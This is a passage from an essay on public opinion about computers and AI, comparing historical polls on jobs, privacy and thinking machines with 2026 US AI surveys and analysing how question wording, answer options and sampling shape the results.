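Comparing users with non-users in the same poll would not settle the question either. People who dislike AI are likely to avoid it, so users would be more favourable on average even if the tools had never changed anyone's mind. Researchers studying computer experience had the same problem. It may be worse with AI in one respect, because many computer studies were of students on compulsory courses, while people who dislike chatbots can often ignore them.

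Familiarity may also affect unease about using a technology differently from concern about its effects on society. Someone who has used a chatbot for a month is probably less nervous about typing a question into it, but she may also have seen it invent a court case and started to wonder which parts of her job it could do. These changes could cancel out in the total score on Wang and Wang's anxiety scale.

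The Ball State surveys found a similar pattern among older adults, who were less resistant to using computers in 1999 than in 1989 but more critical of computers' social effects.

More recent evidence on digital technology in general suggests that this is not unusual. Scimex's *Tech savvy people have the most concerns about technology* describes a study of people in 29 European countries and Israel, in which those with advanced digital skills were the most concerned about digital harms. Young people, older adults and people with low digital literacy, who are usually considered the most vulnerable, seemed the least concerned. Yue Qian, one of the researchers, called the results "dual paradoxes".

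The finding about skills is a paradox only if concern is a kind of computer anxiety that skill ought to remove. If concern is a judgement about risk, people who know more about how companies collect and lose data may have more to base it on. Concern could also lead people to gain skills, since someone worried about fraud has a reason to learn how to protect herself. The study covered digital technology as a whole, so it supports only a cautious inference about AI.

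To learn how using AI affects people's views, researchers would need to interview the same people several times, starting before some of them use it. They could then compare the change among new users with the change over the same months among people who still don't use it. If worry rose five points among new users and ten among non-users, use would seem to have made the increase smaller. The two groups might still differ in ways that affect how their views change. An employer could provide a better test by introducing an AI tool in randomly chosen departments first, because staff would not have chosen whether to use it.

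Such a study would also need separate questions about nervousness in using AI and worry about AI's wider effects. Research on computer anxiety gives some reason to expect that supported practice would reduce nervousness, at least among people who were nervous to begin with. It gives no comparable reason to expect less worry about losing jobs or about who controls the systems.

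## Early polls on computers and what became of the fears

The computer anxiety scales poorly captured worries about jobs or private records, partly because the Computer Anxiety Index left out fears its developers considered rational. Opinion polls captured these worries better. Starting in the 1960s, pollsters asked people what computers would do to society, and enough time has passed to compare the answers with what happened.

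### What pollsters asked

The earliest poll is Robert Lee's national survey of 1963. Lee found two views of the computer, as a useful tool and as an autonomous thinking machine, and the two were independent. Whether people admired computers for their help with science barely predicted whether they were in awe of them. If 80 percent of people had admired the tool and 40 percent had been in awe of the machine, about 32 percent would have done both. A poll that asked only whether people were for or against computers would have missed that the two views were independent.

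The Canadian government commissioned the next detailed survey to find out whether people would accept computer terminals in their homes. Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972) reports on group discussions in Toronto and Montreal, followed by a June 1971 survey of 1,030 people across the country. Only 13 percent said they had direct contact with a computer, although 72 percent had received something at home that a computer had printed, usually a bill. Seventy percent agreed that computers would cause unemployment, 55 percent that they would make people think less, and 37 percent that they threatened personal privacy. Yet 73 percent expected computers to bring more leisure.

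The Centre concluded that most people accepted the benefits of computers to society but feared what computers would mean for their own lives. Its factor analysis fits Lee's result, because loss of control and the benefits of technology came out as separate factors. An earlier volume from the Social Survey Research Centre seems to contradict this, since it reported a very high inverse correlation between acceptance of computers and fear of them. However, the nine statements in the fear score seem to have been among the 19 in the acceptance score. Someone who agreed that computers threaten family life would then have lost points for acceptance and gained points for fear, so the two scores were bound to be inversely correlated.

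David Ahl, who ran the magazine Creative Computing, used a much looser sample. His *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) reports how 843 people in the United States and Germany rated 17 statements between February and July 1975. The magazine had asked students to interview an adult as a classroom exercise and send in the totals, so many respondents were probably pupils and people they knew. Ahl also gives the share of young people or students as 36 percent, but his table lists 300 adults and 543 young people, so 36 percent is the adults' share.

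Two university teams surveyed random samples. In July 1972, La Porte and Metlay asked 980 Californians whether various technologies had made life better or worse (*They Watch and Wonder*, 1973). Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson telephoned 1,076 Texans in early 1984 (*Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies*, 1987). In Australia, a survey published in 1983 found much concern that computers would take jobs, dehumanise people and control their lives.

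The pollster Louis Harris repeatedly asked about privacy. The best account of his results is *Electronic Record Systems and the Privacy Act*, a 1986 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. Harris asked some people whether computers were "an actual threat" to personal privacy in the country. He also asked, "How concerned are you about threats to your personal privacy in America today?"

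| Percent of Americans | 1974 | 1977 | Jan. 1978 | Dec. 1978 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers are an actual threat to privacy | 38 | 41 | – | 54 | 51 |
| Computers are not an actual threat | 41 | 44 | – | 33 | 42 |
| Very concerned about threats to their privacy | – | – | 25 | 31 | 48 |

*Public Concerned About Privacy* (1979) reports a Harris survey for an insurance company in which two out of three Americans were concerned about the threat from computer data banks. That figure probably came from the general question about privacy, which did not mention data banks. If so, it would include people who worried mainly about wiretaps or neighbours' gossip. When Harris asked directly about computers, about half of Americans called them a threat.

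Harris's most quoted result came from a September 1983 poll of 1,256 people, which a telephone company paid for. The Michigan Daily's *Big Brother is here, poll says* (1983) carried a news agency report of his presentation at the Smithsonian Institution that December, three weeks before 1984, the year of George Orwell's novel. Harris said that 84 percent thought it would be "easy, no problem at all" to assemble a file on them covering credit, jobs, phone calls, purchases and travel. The Office of Technology Assessment gave the answer in milder terms, that someone could do this "fairly easily". In the same poll, 83 percent thought that science and technology had done more good than harm.

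| Survey | Statement | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1971 | Computers will cause unemployment | 70 percent |
| Canada, 1971 | Computers make you think individuals are just becoming numbers | 62 percent |
| California, 1972 | Automated factories have made life better | 64 percent |
| Ahl's adults, 1975 | Computers will create as many jobs as they eliminate | 63 percent |
| Harris, 1983 | A master file on a person would be fairly easy to compile | 84 percent |
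| Texas, 1984 | Government will be able to invade privacy with new technology | 52 percent |

### Three tests and two explanations

Researchers can test a fear about computers' effects on society by checking whether the feared thing happened, whether people worried more where the hazard was larger, and whether the worry faded as computers became familiar, regardless of whether the hazard changed.

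If people mostly fear what is new, the fear should fade with time even when the hazard grows. Amy Orben, a psychologist who studies digital technology and young people, describes a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", in which the public becomes alarmed about a new technology, and politicians take up the alarm and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, and before they have learned much, a newer technology causes the next alarm. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* quotes her warning that psychologists play an increasingly prominent part in these cycles. The history of anxiety scales fits her point that scientists start over, since researchers built separate questionnaires for computers, robots and AI.

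Similar alarms go back a long way. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* cites Socrates' complaint that writing would make learners forgetful, and notes that people complained about the printing press mostly while it was new. Its evidence is that people with experience of a technology are less likely to believe it corrupts the young. *Social media and moral panics* adds cheap Victorian crime stories, pinball machines, comic books and violent videos to the list. Most of these alarms were about young people's morals, so they are a better precedent for the fear that computers isolate people than for the fear that governments misuse records.

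The other explanation is that people judged the hazards reasonably well and later events proved them right. If so, worry should last as long as the hazard and be greater among those more exposed to it.

None of the tests is decisive alone. A fear may look groundless afterwards because it prompted people to prevent what they feared. This may have happened in the 1960s, when social scientists proposed a National Data Center to hold statistics from all federal agencies. After hearings from 1966 to 1968, Congress rejected the proposal because members and witnesses feared that the center's role would grow and that it could not protect individual records. Nobody can know whether the center would have been abused. Fading worry is also ambiguous, since a law may have reduced the hazard or people may have given up.

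### Job loss

The Canadians were right that computers would cause unemployment if they meant that some people would lose their jobs, as typists and telephone operators did. The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found in 2003 that routine work, such as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly, had declined most in the American industries that adopted computers fastest. But the evidence is against the Canadians if they meant that the country as a whole would be short of work. Canada's unemployment rate was a little over 6 percent in 1971. It passed 11 percent in the recessions of the early 1980s and early 1990s, but it was below 6 percent in 2019, when most offices could not have functioned without computers.

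As a group, the adults Ahl surveyed predicted more accurately, since most agreed that computers would create as many jobs as they eliminated. His article gives the share who agreed as 70 percent, while his table gives 62.5 percent. Employment in the United States rose from about 86 million in 1975 to about 137 million in 2000, though much of the increase came from population growth and from more women taking paid work.

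The Canadian and American answers look contradictory, perhaps partly because of the wording. Each survey asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and most did, although one statement was pessimistic and the other optimistic. Some respondents agree with almost anything that sounds reasonable. A neutral question, such as whether computers would create more jobs than they eliminated, fewer or about the same, would have avoided this problem.

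The Canadian results give some support to the idea that people worried more if they had more to lose. Among those with family incomes of $12,000 or more, 57 percent expected unemployment, compared with 73 percent of those below $5,000. The figures were 60 percent for professionals and managers and 74 percent for blue-collar workers. People with little money and few qualifications usually find it harder to get another job, which could explain the difference.

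The fears matched later job losses less closely. Clerical and sales staff, many of whom did routine work that computers could take over, were less worried than blue-collar workers, at 68 percent, though a six-point gap between groups of this size could be chance. Women were much more worried than men, by 78 percent to 62. Many women had clerical jobs, but the most worried group was women aged 50 and over, many of whom would have retired before computers reached most offices.

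Nobody repeated the same jobs question often enough to show whether the worry faded. The best substitute is a comparison within the Canadian survey, where 69 percent of people who had some contact with computers or printouts expected unemployment, as did 73 percent of those who had none. The Australian survey suggests that the fear was still common twelve years later, but it used different questions in a different country. People who feared job losses did not necessarily oppose the technology. In California, 64 percent thought that automated factories had made life better, and 19 percent thought they had made it worse.

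### Privacy

The fears about privacy turned out to be the best founded. In the 1980s the Office of Technology Assessment asked federal agencies about their ten largest collections of personal records. The agencies reported 539 collections containing 3.5 billion records, or about 15 for every American, even though the tax service did not reply. Computers handled all the records in 57 percent of the large collections. Only 13 percent of the agencies had audited the quality of their records. The Office also found that agencies increasingly compared databases to look for fraud, and concluded that technology had shifted the balance of the 1974 Privacy Act in the agencies' favour.

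The 84 percent were probably wrong about 1983, when 40 percent of the federal collections were still entirely on paper and different organisations held the other records. But their answer was a very good forecast. In 2013 newspapers revealed that the National Security Agency had been collecting the phone records of millions of Americans, and in 2017 hackers took the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. Companies called data brokers now sell files much like the one Harris described.

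New laws are weaker evidence that the fears were justified, because politicians also pass laws in response to panics. Between 1970 and 1984, Congress passed thirteen laws with protections for personal information, on subjects from credit reports to cable television. Not all experts at the time shared the public's alarm. In 1972 Alan Westin, a law professor at Columbia University, and Michael Baker studied computerised records and concluded that computerisation was less to blame than people had often claimed. They still recommended rules on confidentiality and limits on collecting data. Congress took a similar approach in the Privacy Act, which covers both paper and computer files.

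Worry about computers did not closely follow the size of the hazard. The share of Americans who called computers an actual threat rose by 13 points between 1977 and December 1978, much faster than the number of computers changed. One possible reason is that Harris's survey in late 1978 was entirely about privacy, so people may have answered several questions on the subject before reaching the one on computers. The share stayed about the same from 1978 to 1983, although small computers were spreading quickly. Federal agencies had a few thousand microcomputers in 1980 and about 100,000 in 1985.

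People also misjudged which organisations passed on their records. In Harris's 1983 poll, 75 percent correctly thought that credit bureaus shared information about individuals, which is how the bureaus make money. But about half thought that the Census Bureau did, although the law required it to keep its records confidential. Only 38 percent thought that the FBI did. According to an article by Westin that Ahl's magazine reprinted, the FBI gave arrest records to licensing bodies, banks and local police.

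Some of the concern seems to have been abstract. In 1978, 62 percent of Americans thought it very important to have an independent agency to handle complaints about privacy, but 46 percent opposed creating a National Privacy Protection Agency. The Office of Technology Assessment complained that pollsters had asked a great deal about privacy in general and little about particular practices, such as matching databases. A later National Academies review of polls on surveillance against terrorism found that people defend civil liberties more vigorously in the abstract than when they consider a specific measure. High general concern therefore doesn't show how much surveillance people would refuse.

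Worry about privacy did not fade, and the evidence is clearer on this than on other fears. Creative Computing quotes Westin on a 1970 Harris poll in which one in three Americans worried about invasions of their privacy. In 1983, 77 percent were very or somewhat concerned. A 1997 poll in Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Public Attitudes about the Privacy of Information* found 74 percent concerned, and 29 percent said that they had experienced a serious invasion of their financial or medical information. The questions were not identical, so small differences mean little, but if the worry had come from the novelty of computers, it should have shrunk a lot as they became common. Ten percent of the public owned a computer in 1983. By the mid-1990s, according to a survey on the Pew Research Center's website, nearly one household in three had one and 55 percent of employed people used one at work.

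In 1983 more than half of those most familiar with new technology saw computers as a threat to privacy. In Texas, older people were more pessimistic than younger people on most questions about technology, but age made no significant difference to the answers on privacy once Reese and colleagues controlled for education and income. *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy* (Westin, 2003) describes three periods between 1961 and 2002 in which concern about privacy grew steadily along with new uses of technology.

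Fears about other devices have held up less well. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* cites work on "privacy panic cycles", in which people saw technologies such as early portable cameras as threats and then got used to them. But photographs of strangers became far more common as the worry about cameras faded, which could mean that the practice was harmless or that people had lowered their standards.

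### Dehumanisation

It is hard to say whether computers dehumanised society, because no event would settle it. Large organisations came to identify people by number and deal with them through automatic systems, which some people find degrading and others prefer to queuing. The statement that computers treat everyone as a number is mainly a judgement of these practices, so people who agree with it aren't making a forecast that can turn out wrong.

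In a 1971 national survey sponsored by a federation of computing societies and Time magazine, 54 percent agreed that computers dehumanise people by treating them as numbers. Ahl compared this with his own survey four years later, in which only 37 percent of adults agreed, and called the change "a rather positive shift in attitude". But he relied mostly on students and readers of a computer magazine to find his respondents, about a third of whom had training or experience in using computers. This difference between the samples could explain the whole drop, so the surveys don't establish that fear faded as computers became less novel.

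The answers of Ahl's younger respondents also fit poorly with the novelty explanation. Only 31 percent of them rejected the statement about numbers, compared with 50 percent of the adults. If older people had feared computers because they had not grown up with them, the younger group should have been more likely to reject it.

In Canada, 65 percent of people who had contact with computers or their printouts agreed that individuals were becoming numbers, compared with 51 percent of those without contact. Contact seems mostly to have given people an opinion rather than changed which opinion they held. In both groups 29 percent disagreed, so about 6 percent of those with contact and 20 percent of those without gave no opinion. Among people who had an opinion, 69 percent of those with contact and 64 percent of those without agreed.

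About 19 percent of the adults Ahl surveyed agreed with a related fear, that computers isolate people by preventing normal social interactions. Among the older adults in the Ball State surveys, agreement with a very similar statement nearly doubled between 1989 and 1999, as computers spread. Evidence on whether computers isolate people is mixed. Robert Kraut and his colleagues followed Pittsburgh families who went online in the mid-1990s and found that those who used the internet more became slightly lonelier. When they followed the families for longer, most of the harm disappeared.

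### Thinking machines

When Lee did his survey in 1963, no computer could think in the way his respondents feared, but experts expected this to change soon. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* quotes two forecasts. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation", and Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985. By 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

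The public seems to have been more cautious about the computers of the day than these scientists were about the future. Only 14 percent of the Canadians polled in 1971 agreed that computers could think as humans do, which is too few to support the idea that the public in general mistook computers for minds. More agreed that there was almost no limit to what computers could do (53 percent) and that computers could make some important decisions better than people (35 percent).

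For several decades, anyone could reasonably have cited the fear of thinking machines as an example of panic. Programs that converse fluently and write software did arrive, but long after 1985, so the fear was early. Asking whether a feared thing happened has the weakness that the answer depends on when one asks, and the answer in 1990 would have been different from the answer today. The people who worried in 1963 had no special knowledge of what was coming, so they deserve less credit than someone who had worked out why machines would improve.

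Worry about thinking machines in 1963 can't have reflected the size of the hazard, which was close to zero. Whether the worry later faded is unknown, because these pollsters did not repeat Lee's questions on autonomous machines, as Harris did his own questions on privacy. A later section examines how well people judge AI now that it exists.

### Dread and the unknown

Outside computing too, people's worry often doesn't match the size of the hazard. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed the evidence in *Perception of risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of activities and technologies for riskiness and for qualities such as whether people took the risk voluntarily, could control it or understood it. Ratings of many of these qualities were correlated, and a factor analysis reduced them to two main dimensions.

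Slovic described two factors in how people perceive risk, "dread risk" and "unknown risk". A hazard scores high on dread risk if people feel they can't control it, if it could kill many people at once, and if some people bear the risk while others get the benefits. It scores high on unknown risk when people can't observe the harm, when the harm appears late, or when the hazard is new or scientists don't understand it well. Ordinary people's judgements of risk followed dread most closely, and the more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgements were closer to the expected number of deaths.

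*Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* reports that people saw nuclear power as involuntary, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, but had few such concerns about cars, which kill far more people each year. They thought the harm from microwave ovens was delayed and poorly understood, but also voluntary and unlikely to be catastrophic. Slovic did not regard such judgements as mere ignorance. Someone who cares about who bears a risk, and whether they agreed to it, is considering things that a death count leaves out.

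On this account, novelty is only one of several qualities that make a hazard worrying. A home computer in 1983 was new, but its owner had chosen it and could switch it off, so worry about using it could fade as it became familiar. A credit file was also fairly new, but the person it described had not chosen it, usually could not see who read it, and might find out about a mistake only when a bank refused a loan. Those qualities remained after computers stopped being new. In Ahl's survey, 92 percent of adults agreed that a person could not escape the influence of computers, which suggests they saw their exposure as involuntary.

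The Canadian survey offers a little supporting evidence. Among the most fearful respondents, 37 percent said that they or their immediate family had had trouble with computer errors in bills, credit or subscriptions, compared with 19 percent of the least fearful. Part of the difference may come from the fear score, since one of its nine statements was about computers making serious mistakes. People who dislike computers may also be quicker to blame them for a wrong bill.

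Applying Slovic's dimensions to these polls is an interpretation made afterwards, because none of the pollsters asked people to rate computers for dread or for how well they understood the risks. Slovic also studied mostly hazards that injure or kill, which are a different kind of harm from losing a job or having a stranger read one's medical records. His dimensions help explain why people worry about a hazard, but researchers still need evidence about the hazard itself to judge whether the worry is justified.

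## Polls on AI and the effect of question wording

Polls from the 1970s on computers and jobs seemed to contradict one another, perhaps only because the pollsters had worded their statements differently. Researchers can no longer test this explanation, but they can at least roughly test the effect of wording in polls on AI, because many organisations asked Americans about it within a few months of each other in 2026.

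Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five of these surveys for the website Our World in Data. He used only surveys with probability samples. Quinnipiac University's interviewers called randomly generated phone numbers, and the other four organisations surveyed panels they had recruited at random, mostly by writing to randomly selected addresses.

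All five organisations asked whether AI was good or bad, but in different words. In *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), Pew Research Center asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports the shares who thought that AI did more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years, with "equal" as the middle answer.

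The other two pollsters offered no middle answer. Quinnipiac University Poll asked people whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The research company Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for society, as ABC News reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

| Survey (2026) | Adults and method | Negative | Middle | Positive |
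|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | 3,488, mostly online | 52 percent | 37 percent | 9 percent |
| Gallup, May | 3,270, online | 39 percent | 52 percent | 9 percent |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 1,320, online | 39 percent | 35 percent | 18 percent |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 1,397, by phone | 55 percent | not offered | 34 percent |
| ABC News, October | 2,545, online | 57 percent | not offered | 42 percent |

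In every survey more people were negative than positive, but the gap varied a lot. Pew found nearly six pessimists for every optimist, and Ipsos found about four pessimists for every three optimists.

### The middle option

People with mild opinions have to pick a side when a poll question has no middle answer. In experiments in the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked two random halves of a sample the same question and offered only one half a middle answer. Many more people chose the middle answer when it was offered, but the balance between the two sides usually changed little.

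Gallup's middle answer appears to have drawn disproportionately from people who would otherwise have expected AI to do more good than harm. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 89 percent of people picked a side, and 38 percent of those expected more good than harm. In Gallup's survey, only 48 percent picked a side. If the middle answer had drawn the same proportion from each side, about 18 percent of Gallup's respondents (38 percent of 48 percent) would have chosen "more good", but only 9 percent did.

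One explanation is that optimists hold their opinion more weakly. Ipsos found that 42 percent of respondents thought AI was good for society, including only 2 percent who called it "extremely" good, while 57 percent thought it was bad, including 17 percent who called it "extremely" bad. If most optimists are lukewarm, they have more reason to choose a middle answer. The other explanation is that Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives, while Gallup asked about AI in general.

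In an NBC News poll, the same 1,000 registered voters answered both kinds of question, so differences between samples cannot explain the different results. Smith (2026), in *Poll*, reports that 57 percent thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 34 percent thought the opposite. When asked about their feelings, 46 percent were negative, 26 percent were positive, and 28 percent were neither. Both sides were roughly a fifth to a quarter smaller on the feelings question, much as Schuman and Presser would have predicted. So the weakness of optimists' opinions probably does not fully explain the gap between Gallup and Quinnipiac.

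The 9 percent figure counts people who choose optimism even when they can easily avoid taking a side, and the 34 percent figure includes people who lean toward optimism when pushed to choose, so neither is the true share of optimists.

Leaving out answers such as "neither" can also make people seem to have political preferences they don't hold. According to Fox News (2026), 51 percent of registered voters said in April that the Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent said the Republicans, so almost everyone seemed to have a preference. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) let people answer "neither" or "both equally" in October, and 26 percent chose the Democrats, 19 percent the Republicans and 49 percent neither. Both polls put the Democrats slightly ahead, but only the second shows that about half the public has no confidence in either party on AI.

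Leaving out a compromise answer has the same effect. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. When Quinnipiac offered four answers on what AI companies should do in September 2026, 30 percent chose stopping until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems, and 47 percent chose slowing down. Many people who accept a pause when it is the only cautious answer probably prefer something milder.

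### Society, oneself and particular uses

Roser's title is slightly too strong, because Ipsos also asked people whether AI was good or bad for them personally, and 50 percent said good and 49 percent said bad.

Quinnipiac got a very different answer to a similar question two weeks earlier. In its September survey, also published as *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 34 percent thought AI would do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives, 53 percent thought the opposite, and 13 percent gave no opinion. Even if everyone in the last group had answered "more good", the total would have been only 47 percent, so the higher number of undecided people in a phone poll can't explain the difference. Perhaps people who find a chatbot useful readily call it good for them, but are less sure when they have to weigh its usefulness against every harm. Whether a poll finds that most Americans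 think AI is bad for them therefore depends on how the pollster asks.

Polls about jobs show a similar gap between general and personal views. In March, 70 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents thought AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30 percent of employed respondents were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. These answers are compatible. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would most of the workers who expected to keep theirs.

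The share of people worried about their own jobs also depends on the wording. Annenberg asked people how worried they were about losing their job or having their hours reduced because of AI. Twenty-nine percent were worried, 41 percent were not and 30 percent were not working. About 41 percent of those with work were therefore worried, 11 points more than Quinnipiac found. Reduced hours are less severe and more likely than obsolescence, so more people can imagine them happening.

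Questions about particular uses spread the answers much further:

| Expected impact of AI over ten years (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57 percent | 16 percent |
| The effectiveness of government services | 24 percent | 31 percent |
| Education and skill development | 29 percent | 40 percent |
| Employment and jobs | 12 percent | 58 percent |
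| Children's safety online | 11 percent | 61 percent |
| Personal privacy and data security | 6 percent | 69 percent |

An answer about AI in general must be some mixture of these, and the mixture probably depends on what a person has in mind when asked. Two people with the same views on every row of the table could answer the general question differently if one had just read about a new drug and the other about a data leak.

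One Annenberg item is hard to interpret. It asked about AI's impact on "U.S. competition with China", and 43 percent expected a negative impact, 5 percent expected a positive one, and 30 percent were not sure. A negative impact might mean that the United States falls behind or that the rivalry becomes more dangerous. Ipsos asked a plainer question, and 30 percent saw a big chance that AI would lead to American dominance in the technology.

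### What "concerned" can mean

In its March survey, Quinnipiac asked separately about concern and excitement over AI. Eighty percent of people were very or somewhat concerned and 35 percent were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15 percent were both. Pew instead asked people to compare the two feelings, so someone who was "somewhat concerned" on Quinnipiac's scale could give any of Pew's three answers.

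People who are concerned about AI also have different worries in mind. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a truck driver in Minnesota who mainly worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks but also mentioned the killer robots in *Terminator*. Another person had "all the normal concerns". A poll would presumably count both as concerned.

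People can worry about AI and still use it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that half of Americans, and 48 percent of daily users, described themselves as worried about AI. Wang and Wang count only fear that inhibits people from interacting with AI as AI anxiety, so hardly any of these daily users are anxious by their definition, and a poll that finds widespread worry is not evidence of widespread AI anxiety in this sense. Thirty percent of the Rutgers respondents said they were angry, which the anxiety scales don't measure.

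The parties also look more divided when polls use stronger words. In Pew's survey, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited, a gap of seven points. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned, but 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were *very* concerned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap in September, when 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

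Wording matters most in questions about human extinction. Quinnipiac asked in September how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. The other pollsters asked how likely such a disaster was.

| Answer | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival (Quinnipiac, September) | 73 percent |
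| At least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Politico, September) | about two-thirds |
| High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI (Ipsos, October) | 33 percent |
| "Almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity (Politico, September) | 17 percent |

Some of the 73 percent are presumably concerned without expecting a catastrophe. Quinnipiac's question contains two hedges, "could" and "potentially", and concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might reasonably be very concerned, since one-thousandth of eight billion lives is eight million. Roser reads the figure as the share who believe there is a risk, which is fair if "risk" includes very small risks.

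*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) overstates the Politico result. Politico's question asked people to judge chances and did not measure terror. A "moderate" chance can also mean 5 percent to one person and 40 percent to another. Even "almost certain" is ambiguous here, because people could be almost certain that AI is *able* to destroy humanity without thinking that it will.

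Ipsos's 33 percent is better evidence of how many people think the danger is large. It was well below the shares who saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73 percent) or eliminating many jobs (65 percent).

Polls find lower levels of worry when they ask people to rank their concerns. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, only 33 percent picked autonomous AI agents, while 52 percent picked humans using AI to do harm. Someone worried about both could pick only one, so the 33 percent understates how many people worry about AI acting on its own.

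### Agreement, order and definitions

People's tendency to agree with any statement may have distorted the jobs polls of the 1970s. One of Schuman and Presser's experiments shows this tendency clearly. They asked half the sample whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60 percent did. They asked the other half about the reverse statement, and about 57 percent agreed. If both halves held the same opinions, at least 17 percent of people would have agreed with whichever statement they were given.

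The tendency to agree with any statement could affect University of Wisconsin-Madison (2026), a survey on AI and science. In the survey, 69.5 percent agreed that using AI in science would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7 percent agreed that it would have valuable ones. A person can consistently agree with both statements. But if 10 percent of people agreed with everything, excluding them would reduce agreement to 66 percent for harmful outcomes ((69.5 − 10) / 90) and 46 percent for valuable ones ((51.7 − 10) / 90). More people would still agree about harmful outcomes than about valuable ones, but those who agreed about valuable ones would no longer be a majority.

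A yes-or-no list can also mislead when only some of the answers are reported. CBS News (2026) asked whether AI companies were trying to encourage four uses of AI. Seventy-eight percent of respondents said yes for replacing human workers, 78 percent for giving the companies more power, 71 percent for making scientific and medical advances, and 68 percent for making tasks easier. The public would look very cynical from the first two figures alone and trusting from the last two.

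Most of the main AI polls avoid agreement bias by having people choose between opposing answers. This bias is therefore a poor explanation for the negative results in Roser's comparison.

The order of the answers can matter too, since people reading a list online may favour the first answer that seems acceptable, and people listening on the phone may favour the last one they heard. Pew shows "more excited" first to some people and "more concerned" first to others, and keeps "equally" last. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), half the sample saw the answers in reverse order. Order can still influence each person, but the effects roughly cancel out in the total.

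Question order is harder to deal with. Respondents may be gloomier about AI in general after questions about hacking and job losses than after questions about medicine. Harris's privacy poll of late 1978 may have had this problem, and long surveys about AI could have it now. Shuffling the items within a list helps, but most pollsters ask the main questions in a fixed order.

The definition of AI that a poll gives also influences answers, though less obviously. In March, Quinnipiac's interviewers described AI as technology that lets computers do things humans typically do, "such as creating text, images, and making decisions". Pew now gives no definition, but its 2021 definition mentioned recognising speech and pictures. Kieslich and colleagues found that Germans felt more threatened by AI that makes decisions than by AI that recognises things, so mentioning decisions could make people slightly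 more negative.

All these comparisons between polls are flawed because the wording changed along with the month, the sample and often the method. A split-sample experiment avoids this problem by giving two wordings to random halves of one sample in the same week. The main 2026 pollsters divide their samples, but mostly for other reasons. Ipsos, for example, asked each half of its October sample different questions to cover more subjects.

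An experiment would cost little. The margin of error for each of Ipsos's halves was 2.8 points, so the margin for a difference between them is

√(2.8² + 2.8²) ≈ 4 points

The AI polls discussed here often differ by 10 points or more, so a single ordinary poll could show how much of the difference comes from wording. Some of the data needed already exists. The questionnaire published by Pew Research Center (2026) includes an instruction for programmers to record the order in which each person saw the answers to the question about AI's pace, so a researcher with the data file could calculate the effect of order.

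### Who answers

Roser left out polls based on opt-in panels, which anyone can join, often for small payments. As an example of what can go wrong, he cites an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its random panel the same question, 3 percent agreed.

Careless answers alone can produce an error of this size. If 17.5 percent of the opt-in respondents had agreed with everything and the rest had answered like Pew's, the total would have been 17.5 + 0.825 × 3, or 20 percent. Careless answers distort estimates of common opinions much less. If 10 percent of people agree with everything, a true figure of 3 percent becomes 13 percent, more than four times as high, but a true figure of 64 percent becomes only 68 percent.

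YouGov, which polls for CBS News and The Economist, uses an opt-in panel and adjusts the results to match the population. Its AI polls don't show much careless answering. In YouGov (2026), only 1 percent said that AI was advancing too slowly. If there were four possible answers, people answering at random would have chosen that one about a quarter of the time, so at most about 4 percent of the sample answered at random.

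Poll results need the most caution when a small share of respondents gives an extreme answer. If Politico's 2,000 respondents also came from an opt-in panel, some of the 17 percent who were "almost certain" about the destruction of humanity may not have been reading closely.

Even a random panel misses people who refuse to join it, and those who dislike technology might be especially unwilling to join an online one. Quinnipiac's phone poll partly avoids this problem, and its results are not much gloomier than those of the online polls, which is mildly reassuring.

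### Concern and priority

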